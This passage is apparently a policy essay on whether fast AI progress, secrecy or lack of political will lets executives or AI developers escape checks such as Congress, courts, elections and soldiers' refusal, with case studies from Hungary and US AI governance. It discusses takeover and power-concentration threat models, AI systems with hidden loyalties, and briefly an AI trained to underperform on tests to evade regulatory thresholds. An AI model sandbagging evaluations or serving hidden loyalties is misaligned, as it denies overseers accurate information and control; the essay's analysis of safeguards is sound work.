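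Widespread private ownership makes a state monopoly less likely, but it also means that developers' leaders could gain unchecked power. They can have both a commercial lead and privileged access to systems that the government needs, whereas the nuclear physicists of 1946 had no product to sell and no prospect of governing.

Decisions to use AI are also smaller and more numerous than decisions to launch missiles. A single rule about who may launch covers the most dangerous moment in nuclear policy, but agencies could use AI in thousands of decisions about tax, policing and intelligence, many of which would look too minor for Congress to debate. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, of which agencies had deployed or were piloting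 1,818.

### AI inside the executive branch

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security, examines the most secret of these uses in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Even experts often can't explain why an AI system reached a conclusion, and classification hides how agencies use the system. An official who acted on a flawed recommendation might not know why it was flawed, and outsiders who could have found the flaw would not know the system existed. Deeks worries that Congress and the courts could then no longer tell whether officials had acted lawfully and competently.

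One of Deeks's proposals would treat the riskiest uses of AI in national security much like covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge. A president has to approve each covert operation in writing and tell the intelligence committees in Congress. Similar rules for AI would create a record and make someone accountable, but they would not give Congress a vote.

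In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect further advances in AI to strengthen the executive branch as a whole at the expense of Congress and the courts, unless policies are adopted to prevent this. One reason is that data centres and model weights (the files that contain a trained model) are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of people. The executive also has more tasks to automate and a single head, while Congress has to find agreement among hundreds of members.

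Forethought and others worry that AI could replace people who might refuse a president's orders. Officials who break the law today may fear prosecution under the next president, and employees have exposed scandals such as the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An AI system would not fear prosecution, and its designers would build it to protect government secrets. It could also act before a court could grant an injunction, and if it acted online, its victims might never learn that the government was responsible.

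AI could restore the presidential control that permanent officials escape in Glennon's account. Authority might pass first from Congress to the agencies and then from the agencies to the president's own staff. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made part of this argument in a 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, warning that AI could carry a president's preferences into decisions at every level of government. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) considers a model centred on the Oval Office. The *Washington Examiner* article argues the opposite, that automation is making the bureaucracy harder to dismiss. Much depends on who can change the systems' instructions and whether anyone else can see the changes.

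O'Keefe and colleagues present their view as a hypothesis, say they do not know how quickly AI will transform government, and note that governments are slow to adopt software. Nobody has yet measured a loss of congressional or judicial power caused by AI, so the argument rests on how the systems would probably work and on older trends, such as the growth of government by agency.

They would rather design checks into the systems than keep AI out of government, and they ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress and comply automatically with court orders. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), O'Keefe proposes requiring Congress to approve the uses most open to abuse before they begin. Unlike Deeks's proposal, this would make delay in Congress hold up the executive instead of helping it, as delay does under most delegated powers.

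### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he has renamed "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology programmes.

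Trump did not say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The force must produce a report within 120 days. Its recommendations will cover how agencies can respond better under their existing powers, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). Under its charter, the force is to plan for AI-enabled threats and prevent "overregulation". Clayton has cited rivalry as a reason for speed, saying that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

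The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so the 120 days run until 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. They commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and told companies not to delay reporting incidents.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build the system that companies use to report hacks and other incidents. His department is fighting Anthropic in court, and Anthropic would be one of the companies reporting to him. If the system works, the government will learn of dangers sooner, but the warnings will go to officials who answer to the president, and Congress and the public may not hear of them.

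On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The new task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

On 3 December members of Clayton's force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They also said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date. None of the published terms includes a penalty for breaking these promises.

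The force has therefore moved faster than Congress but has not yet decided much. Trump created it 80 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. Its report is due about seven months after that disclosure, longer than the shortest reference takeoff. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 are much stronger evidence of the executive's speed, and they relied on powers that existed before the force.

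### What limits the shift

The government still depends on the companies for access. Under the order that gave the NSA its testing role, the government only asks developers to share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to ExecutiveGov, a June 2026 presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. Using several suppliers, which Forethought also recommends, protects against a disloyal company but does much less against a president who commands all the systems.

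Trump used the same memorandum to cancel the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). A later president could cancel Trump's policy just as quickly, so rules of this kind restrain officials only as long as the president wants them to.

Executive orders also have legal limits. In December 2025 Trump signed one against state AI laws he considers burdensome, but Baker Botts' *March 2026* explains that it did not itself override any of them. It directed agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits against states and conditions on federal funding. Courts have also narrowed some delegated powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Its ruling against Trump's tariffs removed a power he had claimed. Judges still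 defer to the government on security, however, and that deference helped the Pentagon against Anthropic.

Elections can revive oversight too. Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up'* (2026) compares the swing to the Democrats in November with the one that followed the Watergate scandal. The Congress elected after Watergate recovered some authority. In January 1975 the Senate began an investigation of the intelligence agencies that exposed illegal spying on Americans. It led to permanent intelligence committees and, in October 1978, to a law requiring court orders for much of the agencies' domestic surveillance. The process took 45 months, longer than a three-year takeoff. The law also created a court, which later secretly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

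National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Democratic House committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Compliance is voluntary so far, as it is under the administration's reporting scheme. Once the same leaders have subpoena power in January, a company would have to answer to both Congress and the executive branch, and legislators could compare what it told them with what it had told Clayton's force.

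Trump's force also does not yet transfer authority to the executive, because Congress has given it no new powers and companies can still refuse most of what it asks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Democrat Lori Trahan criticised the plan for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. But if Congress responded by giving the force broad powers, that would be a step in the delegation described above. Under its charter, the group is reportedly to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches. If Clayton's report recommends such a law, the new Congress will have to decide whether companies should report only to the president's officials or also to congressional committees.

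## How checks can erode without a fast takeoff

An elected government can weaken the checks on its power without a crisis or a new technology. Over several years it can replace judges, take over a broadcaster and rewrite an election law, each time by a lawful vote. Political scientists call this backsliding. If AI helped such a government, slow AI progress might not protect those checks, because opponents would have years to respond but no single event would persuade them to start.

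In the invented example at the start, a ten-year takeoff leaves a response window of up to 122 months, because events come to light after 4 months. If each step is too small to alarm anyone until near the end, a longer takeoff also stays hidden for longer. If it stays hidden for 112 months, the window is 120 + 6 − 112 = 14 months, the same as in a one-year takeoff, and the legislature that needs 16 months is again two months late.

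Small steps can add up even if each is too small to alarm people. Suppose people protest only when a court or parliament loses more than a tenth of its strength at once. Twelve steps that each remove 5% of what remains would leave it with about 54% of its original strength without causing any protest.

### Backsliding by legal steps

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while what she called executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, had become more common. These leaders usually work through parliaments, courts or referendums, so they can claim a democratic mandate for each change. Bermeo argued that gradual backsliding often lacks both a shock that moves people to act and leaders who can rally them.

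Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman compared 16 countries, including Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, in *Backsliding* (2021). Polarised politics usually helped an autocratic leader win office, and a loyal majority in parliament then let that leader act against other institutions. They concluded that moving in small steps itself helps such a leader, because supporters get used to each change and opponents may not realise how far the contest has tilted against them until it is hard to win.

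Some countries become less democratic so gradually that even specialists identify the change late. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries and combines their ratings into an index from 0 to 1, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) added Cambodia to its list of countries becoming less democratic only with the data for 2025. It dates Cambodia's decline from 2015, but the change each year had been marginal.

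That ten-year lag overstates how long the public was unaware of the decline. The researchers wait for a large total decline so that errors in the ratings do not set off false alarms. But people could see what was happening in Cambodia long before the index crossed its threshold. The country's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, which made news around the world. Late detection therefore explains only part of the failure.

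### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in Hungary's April 2010 election and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. It gave itself the power to nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement, then enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. In April 2011, about five weeks after Fidesz introduced a new constitution, parliament adopted it without the support of any opposition party.

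Another law lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and forced out more than 200. The EU's highest court ruled against it in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar, called the result a "Frankenstate". Orbán's defenders could find each rule in some respectable democracy, though none of those democracies had combined them.

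The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutions, criticised Hungary's new one in June 2011, two months after its adoption. But the European Parliament did not begin the procedure that can suspend a member state's voting rights until September 2018. The procedure then stalled, because it needs the agreement of every other government. The EU froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding in December 2022.

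Nord and colleagues classify Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018, meaning a state whose multiparty elections are not free and fair. Its democracy score fell by 0.451 over its whole decline, the largest fall among the 44 countries they list as becoming less democratic. Yet Orbán was also popular. His party, Fidesz, won 54% of the vote in 2022, though it had the support of most of the media.

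Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats. An election law that Orbán's Fidesz had written to favour the largest party enlarged Tisza's majority. Opponents had time to act and recognised the danger within months, but they needed 16 years to reverse it, which supports the claim that slow erosion can defeat checks. But the erosion was never complete, because officials still counted the votes, and Orbán conceded and left office.

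### How often countries recover

Hungary took unusually long to recover. According to the V-Dem Institute, 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 ended in a recovery after democracy had broken down. Most of those declines stopped fairly soon, within five years on average. Over the last 30 years, 54% of the democracies that broke down recovered.

*How democracies prevail* (2021) found that democracies have usually avoided starting to slide toward autocracy, but have become much less resilient since the end of the Cold War. Once a slide began, only about one in five avoided a breakdown. Current slides have so far led to breakdown less often. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list, 28 were democracies when their slides began, and 15 of those have broken down. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the last two years, so more may break down.

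These counts depend on what qualifies as a recovery. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, count only recoveries that closely follow a slide and are linked to it, which leaves out countries that became democratic again after decades of dictatorship. Many recoveries also don't last. Nearly 90% of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 did not keep their regained level of democracy for five years.

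The ratings are open to question because experts may grow more pessimistic as they read more bad news. Political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at countable measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Their result casts more doubt on the size of the trend than on cases such as Hungary, where the changes to courts and election law are documented.

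Backsliding can also be quick. V-Dem's democracy rating for the United States fell by 24% in 2025, a drop that has typically taken other countries about a decade. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third, while the ratings for elections stayed stable. No AI takeoff caused this decline. Most past backsliding was slow, but a government that already controls the legislature can weaken several checks in a year.

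### How AI could remove the need for people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause a similar erosion without any sudden jump in capability. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Nobody has seen a society that could do without human labour, so it is easy to underestimate how much that need protects people.

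Replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems would weaken checks on power most directly. A government has reasons to do this that are unrelated to seizing power. Rival states are automating, and AI systems cost less than staff, work all night and do not take bribes. They also do not build power bases or refuse orders on principle. Each replacement may improve a public service, so voters may welcome it.

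If automated forces replace police and soldiers, the loss of their ability to refuse orders becomes apparent only when somebody gives an order that people would once have refused. Rulers have also had to avoid mistreating the communities from which they recruit police and soldiers, since those forces might overthrow them or stand aside while others did. An automated force removes that constraint because it isn't recruited from any community. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could let a state predict unrest and shut it down before a protest grew large enough to exert pressure.

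Governments could lose another reason to listen to citizens if the source of their tax revenue changed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has an incentive to keep them educated, healthy and productive. That incentive would shrink if a few AI companies paid most of the tax. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get their income from oil or other sources that do not depend on their citizens' work and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

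The evidence on whether oil wealth holds back democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it generally does not. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people's labour.

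The United States is a long way from that point. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in the 2024 budget year, and corporate taxes about 11%. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Their argument concerns what would happen if AI did most of the work, and these statistics do not yet show a shift in that direction.

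Wages could also give a false sense of safety. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over a growing share of tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would look stronger than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

AI systems could take over policy advice even if every official kept their title. Ministers would ask these systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. As laws grew more complex, citizens and legislators would need AI to understand them, and a committee checking the advice might have to rely on another AI system. Whoever controlled these systems could influence decisions without holding office, and biased advice would also cause the epistemic interference that Hadshar describes.

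Attempts to protect people in one area can expose them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food and housing, but they would depend on the state for their livelihood while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that humanity as a whole will lose influence, which in their account can happen without a small group ending up in charge. Even the people nominally at the top might only approve what their systems recommend. The mechanisms the paper describes matter for power concentration because the people who could refuse a leader seeking unchecked control would already be gone, without the leader having had to remove them.

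*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. The assumption is essential because people would keep much of their leverage if progress stalled while governments still needed most of their staff. Hadshar made a similar point in an 80,000 Hours interview, saying that if AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of the kind history has already seen.

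### Hadshar's scenario, 2029 to 2035

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar shows how these changes could combine. In her Apex AI scenario, the government creates a council because it fears China will overtake it. Apex uses its lead to win three of the council's nine seats, and it supplies the council with security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI and income redistribution. Most citizens have access only to limited versions of the systems it uses. By 2035 executives at Apex and its partner Paradox could seize control of the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

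The political change in this story is gradual, but it depends on an intelligence explosion. Apex gets its seats because it reaches automated research first, and the government creates the council because AI is advancing so fast. The American economy triples by 2035, or grows about 20% a year counting from 2029. The scenario therefore cannot show that checks would erode in the same way under gradual progress.

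Without an intelligence explosion, several companies might stay roughly level, and a president could switch advisers or ask two suppliers the same question. Tax revenue could still shift, because the shift depends on how much work AI does rather than on which company leads. Hadshar, however, expects significant gaps between companies even without a large explosion, because wealthier organisations can buy more computing power and put AI to work sooner.

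In the interview she describes a future where elections continue, but parties use AI systems supplied by large technology companies to choose their candidates. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever promises the best handouts. A few oligarchs secretly decide foreign policy and investment and shape the information people receive, while most people grow richer and go along happily. Voters would have to both notice this control and be willing to oppose it, and those who noticed might still prefer the money.

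### Whether leverage lasts long enough

Past recoveries from democratic decline show what opponents would need to keep. A V-Dem study of eight recoveries found that they tended to combine mass protest, a change of government, a united opposition, working constraints on the executive and support from abroad, according to a summary in Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence*. Elections were the turning point in many current cases, including Poland in 2023 and Botswana in 2024, where the ruling party lost power after nearly 60 years.

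Winning an election was sometimes not enough to secure office. The commanders of Brazil's army and air force later testified that they had refused to support Jair Bolsonaro's plan to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. In Guatemala, prosecutors tried to overturn the 2023 election of Bernardo Arévalo, and Indigenous groups led weeks of road blockades in protest. Arévalo took office in January 2024.

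Workers were decisive in making Slobodan Milošević accept his defeat in Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election. When he refused to concede, miners at Kolubara, whose coal produced about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. Police sent to break the strike let thousands of supporters join the miners. Milošević conceded about a week after the strike began.

| Leverage | Example | How AI could weaken it |
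|---|---|---|
| Votes | Poland, 2023 | Parties and voters rely on advisers that a few companies control |
| Refusal by soldiers and police | Brazil, 2022 | Automated forces obey whoever controls them |
| Strikes | Serbia, 2000 | Mines and power stations run without workers |
| Taxes | No recent case | A few companies pay most of the revenue |

Votes depend on the other forms of leverage. The law can still count every vote equally after labour has lost its value, but somebody has to make the losing side leave office. Jair Bolsonaro could not find enough officers to help him stay in power after he lost Brazil's 2022 election, an obstacle that an automated army would have removed.

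The question is therefore whether AI would replace these people before a reversal comes. Suppose a slide starts on the same day as a takeoff and takes five years to reverse, about the average for slides that countries reversed. Armies would probably need at least three years to replace their soldiers once the technology existed. In a one-year takeoff, automated forces could be ready as early as year four, a year before the reversal. In a three-year takeoff, they would not be ready until about year six, only about a year after the reversal. In a ten-year takeoff, they would not be ready until about year 13, eight years after it.

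By that estimate, slow progress protects people because it preserves their leverage for longer. But the estimate is generous, because it leaves out backsliding that nobody reversed. A government that feared its own soldiers could also automate the units around the capital first. Backsliding as long as Hungary's would outlast the 13 years that a ten-year takeoff and the replacement of soldiers might take together. Backsliding could also begin late in a takeoff, when little time was left to reverse it.

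In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, political scientist Carolina Plescia stresses acting early because damaged institutions are much harder to repair. In Poland, for example, Donald Tusk's government took office in December 2023 and set out to restore independent courts and media, but Nord and colleagues still rate the country below its 2015 level. Tusk knew which judges his predecessors had appointed, whereas a new government that inherited AI systems with hidden loyalties to the old one might not know which of them to replace.

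## Whether secrecy and political will matter more than speed

Hungary's opposition had 16 years and could read every law Orbán's party passed, so checks on power can fail for reasons other than a lack of time. Two strong alternative explanations are that the people who could stop a power grab don't find out soon enough, and that they find out but choose not to act.

### What hidden months cost

In the invented example at the start, a one-year takeoff leaves a response window of 14 months if events stay hidden for 4. If they stay hidden for 12, the window is 12 + 6 − 12 = 6 months. The legislature that needs 16 months would then be 10 months late, and an official with delegated power, who could respond in 7 months, would be a month late. Only a safeguard already in force, which needs 6 months, would act in time.

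Eight extra months of secrecy reduce the legislature's time to respond by as much as a takeoff that is eight months shorter. But when progress is slow, secrecy has to last much longer to keep the legislature from acting in time. To leave it less than ten months, the group would have to stay hidden for more than 26 months of a three-year takeoff, or more than 110 months of a ten-year one.

OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 six months before the public could, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. He also cites METR's finding from early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Those figures measure how long outsiders waited for a model, not how long a company could hide what it was doing with one, which could be much longer.

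The gap between unreleased and public models may be growing. In late 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the claim that these models are far more capable than public ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal might protect the public from misuse, but it would also give a few people exclusive access for longer.

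The Axios report also shows that secrets leak while companies still employ thousands of people. But an insider's account is often hard to check, and several of the claims about these models come from anonymous sources.

### What developers have to disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European rules treat AI that a company uses only internally. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and competitors find the model's faults even if the company doesn't report them. Internal use produces no such evidence, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. The table shows the main duties as they stood in January 2026.

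| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on a model | When outsiders get access | When outsiders get access | When the model goes on the market |
| Report on internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General description of safety procedures |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes, even if the model is unreleased |

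California and New York both shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. New York also requires large developers to register, and California protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report concerns.

Both state laws leave much to the companies' own judgement. They require a risk review before a company uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day. By March it could be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. Regulators would then receive a summary without the test data behind it, and neither state law gives them a way to verify it.

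Quarterly reports are also slow for the shortest takeoffs. A development that began the day after one report might go unreported for three months, which is most of a four-month takeoff.

Power concentration is largely outside the scope of these reports. California's law defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as the FRONTIER Act. A company could report honestly every quarter without mentioning that its chief executive was using a model to plan a campaign against a legislature.

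A federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about, and the bill's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only once the system left the company.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. It applies to systems that a provider supplies "for own use", which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues read as including internal deployment (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). General-purpose models come under the Act only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo argues that building a model into an internal system counts as doing so. However, the Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service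 for others and do not affect people's rights. It is also unclear how far the Act applies when an American company uses a system only in the United States.

The July attack on Hugging Face made this dispute more urgent. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, by OpenAI's own account, a model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. She warns companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the Act.

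Who receives the information also matters. California's reports are confidential, but officials may pass them to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government. That gives people outside the president's control a chance to notice a problem. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

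Federal proposals could narrow that route. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would override some state disclosure laws and have developers report major incidents to the Commerce Department, which the president controls. The federal government also keeps secrets. In September the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, although the largest companies had read it, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

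*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that governments confidentially collect better data, perhaps as industry-wide totals, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Industry totals would show a general acceleration but could hide one company pulling far ahead, the development that matters most here. Chan and colleagues also want policymakers to consider having independent experts test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants.

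For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used those models. Because this access is voluntary, a company with something to hide could refuse the next request.

### Knowing and not acting

An institution may have the facts, the legal power and enough time, and still do nothing. On 6 January 2021 a crowd attacked the US Capitol while the country watched on television. The House impeached President Trump a week later for inciting it. On 13 February the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him, ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Seven Republicans voted with all the Democrats.

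Secrecy does not explain Trump's acquittal in his second impeachment trial, since senators had been in the Capitol during the attack. Time played a small part, because several senators who voted to acquit argued that the Senate could not try a president who had left office, as Trump had on 20 January. A faster trial would have removed that argument but might not have changed the votes.

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes offered a general explanation in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). The framers of the US constitution expected members of Congress to defend Congress against the president. Levinson and Pildes argue that members mostly defend their party, so Congress checks a president much more when the other party controls it. Divided government slows important bills, but it also gives the majority in at least one chamber a motive to investigate the president.

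Money from the AI industry may be another reason for inaction. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation, and on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI called again for tighter rules, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

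The companies may have more influence over what a law contains than over whether Congress passes one. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act covers an executive who uses AI to gain political power.

Fear of a foreign rival makes inaction easier to defend. AP reports that Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry because he considers it critical to global competition and the stock market. Some legislators may also gain from the concentration of power. In Hungary, for example, Orbán's two-thirds majority voted for the laws that weakened the courts, and its members kept their seats for years.

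A lack of political will explains why AI safety bills stalled in 2026 better than secrecy does. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and companies had publicly admitted to serious incidents. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. However, some members of Congress sincerely thought regulation would do harm, and nobody was visibly trying to seize power, so Congress might still act against a coup even though it hesitated over safety audits.

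New facts can also create political will. Burglars working for President Nixon's campaign broke into the Democrats' offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. Most Republicans in Congress stood by him for two years, partly because some of the evidence against him was secret. On 5 August 1974, after the Supreme Court had ordered him to hand over his tapes, he released a recording of himself approving a plan to obstruct the FBI's investigation. The Republicans on the House committee who had voted against impeachment turned against him, and he announced his resignation three days after the release.

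### Four combinations

The table uses the same invented figures, with a fast takeoff of one year and a gradual takeoff of ten years. Events stay hidden for 4 months in the visible cases. In the hidden cases, they stay hidden for 12 months of the fast takeoff and 112 months of the gradual one.

| Case | Response window (at most) | Checks that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and visible | 14 months | Temporary court orders, emergency powers already in law, quick votes, refusal by soldiers and officials |
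| Fast and hidden | 6 months | Safeguards already in force, insiders who refuse or leak |
| Gradual and visible | 122 months | All of the above, plus elections, trials, detailed rules and rival companies |
| Gradual and hidden | 14 months | Elections, term limits and regular audits while the secret lasts, then the quick checks |

South Korea's failed martial law was fast and visible, and parliament defeated it overnight. Opponents of a gradual, hidden takeover have an extra advantage, because some checks, such as elections and term limits, operate on fixed dates even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. Voters may remove a president over inflation, for example. These checks would interrupt a ten-year plan several times but might never fall within a one-year plan.

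The checks in the table differ in how many people must be willing to act. A court order requires one injured plaintiff and one judge, while an expiring law, like the one behind the NSA's phone programme, lapses without anyone acting. When a leader controls the legislature's majority, these checks are more useful than a power that the majority must vote to use.

### When overseers get the same tools

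The speed of AI progress matters only relative to the speed of the people responding. If AI made everything nine times faster, including the legislature, the three-year takeoff would last four months and its 38-month window would shrink to 4.2 months. The legislature would still act in time, because its response would take only 1.8 months.

But equal tools remove the danger of speed only if institutions can also reduce the delays that software cannot shorten. If 4 of the legislature's original 16 months are notice periods and hearing dates, and the other 12 months shrink to 1.3, the response takes 5.3 months and comes more than a month late.

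Overseers and rivals would also have to get AI tools at the same time as the group attempting a takeover. Chan and colleagues say the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But if progress were ten times faster, the two-month lead that METR measured would be worth 20 months of progress at today's pace. Forethought warns that overseers may be unable to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems if the developer is far ahead of them technically. Rivals with equal tools can expose or resist a takeover, unless they prefer to join it.

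### Why speed makes both problems worse

A fast takeoff gives secrets less time to come out. Suppose insiders have a 10% chance of exposing a plan in any month. The chance of exposure during a four-month takeoff is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. It rises to 72% over one year and 98% over three. The real monthly chance would probably fall as AI replaced the staff who could talk, which might happen sooner in a faster takeoff.

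Faster AI progress also leaves less time to persuade or replace people who refuse to act. If a legislative majority refuses, replacing it in an election adds an average of 14 months to the 16 the legislature needs to act, for a total of 30. That fits within the 38-month window of a three-year takeoff but not the 14-month window of a one-year takeoff.

Political will for strong safeguards may be greatest before takeoff begins. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support them while they cannot tell who will gain the advantage. Once one company or faction is clearly ahead, its leaders have less to fear from a lack of checks, and a short takeoff leaves little time between the first sign of a lead and a clear one.

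Speed can help opponents, because people notice sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. An abrupt jump in AI capabilities might frighten a divided legislature into acting, as the collapse of Lehman Brothers did in 2008. But legislators would have to see the jump, and a developer that kept its best models secret could complete a short takeoff before they noticed.

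## Speeding up institutions or slowing down AI

Deciding a month faster helps a legislature as much as a takeoff that lasts a month longer, but different people have to act in each case. Legislators can prepare their own institutions years ahead, while slowing AI takes either an agreement between rival developers or a government willing to compel them.

### Deciding in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. For example, a law could send in inspectors, or require the legislature to vote within a fixed number of days, once a developer crosses a set threshold.

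Suppose a law had ordered an inspection of any developer whose AI systems handled a quarter of its research with only broad human supervision. It would have applied to Anthropic by August 2026. Five months earlier, the share there was 1%, and many legislators would have thought the threshold was years away. A trigger like this removes the time needed to notice a change and decide how to respond. In the invented example, only the four months of enforcement would remain, which fits even the six-month window of a four-month takeoff.

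The weakness is that developers do most of the measuring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a company might train its AI to do badly on tests to stay under a limit. Auditors could check for this by giving the AI extra training on the tested tasks or by using other AI systems to search the company's research records.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers agree to stop certain work whenever a test finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. A test for weapons skills would miss a concentration of political power, so a trigger for that risk would have to measure something else, such as how many ministries depend on one supplier.

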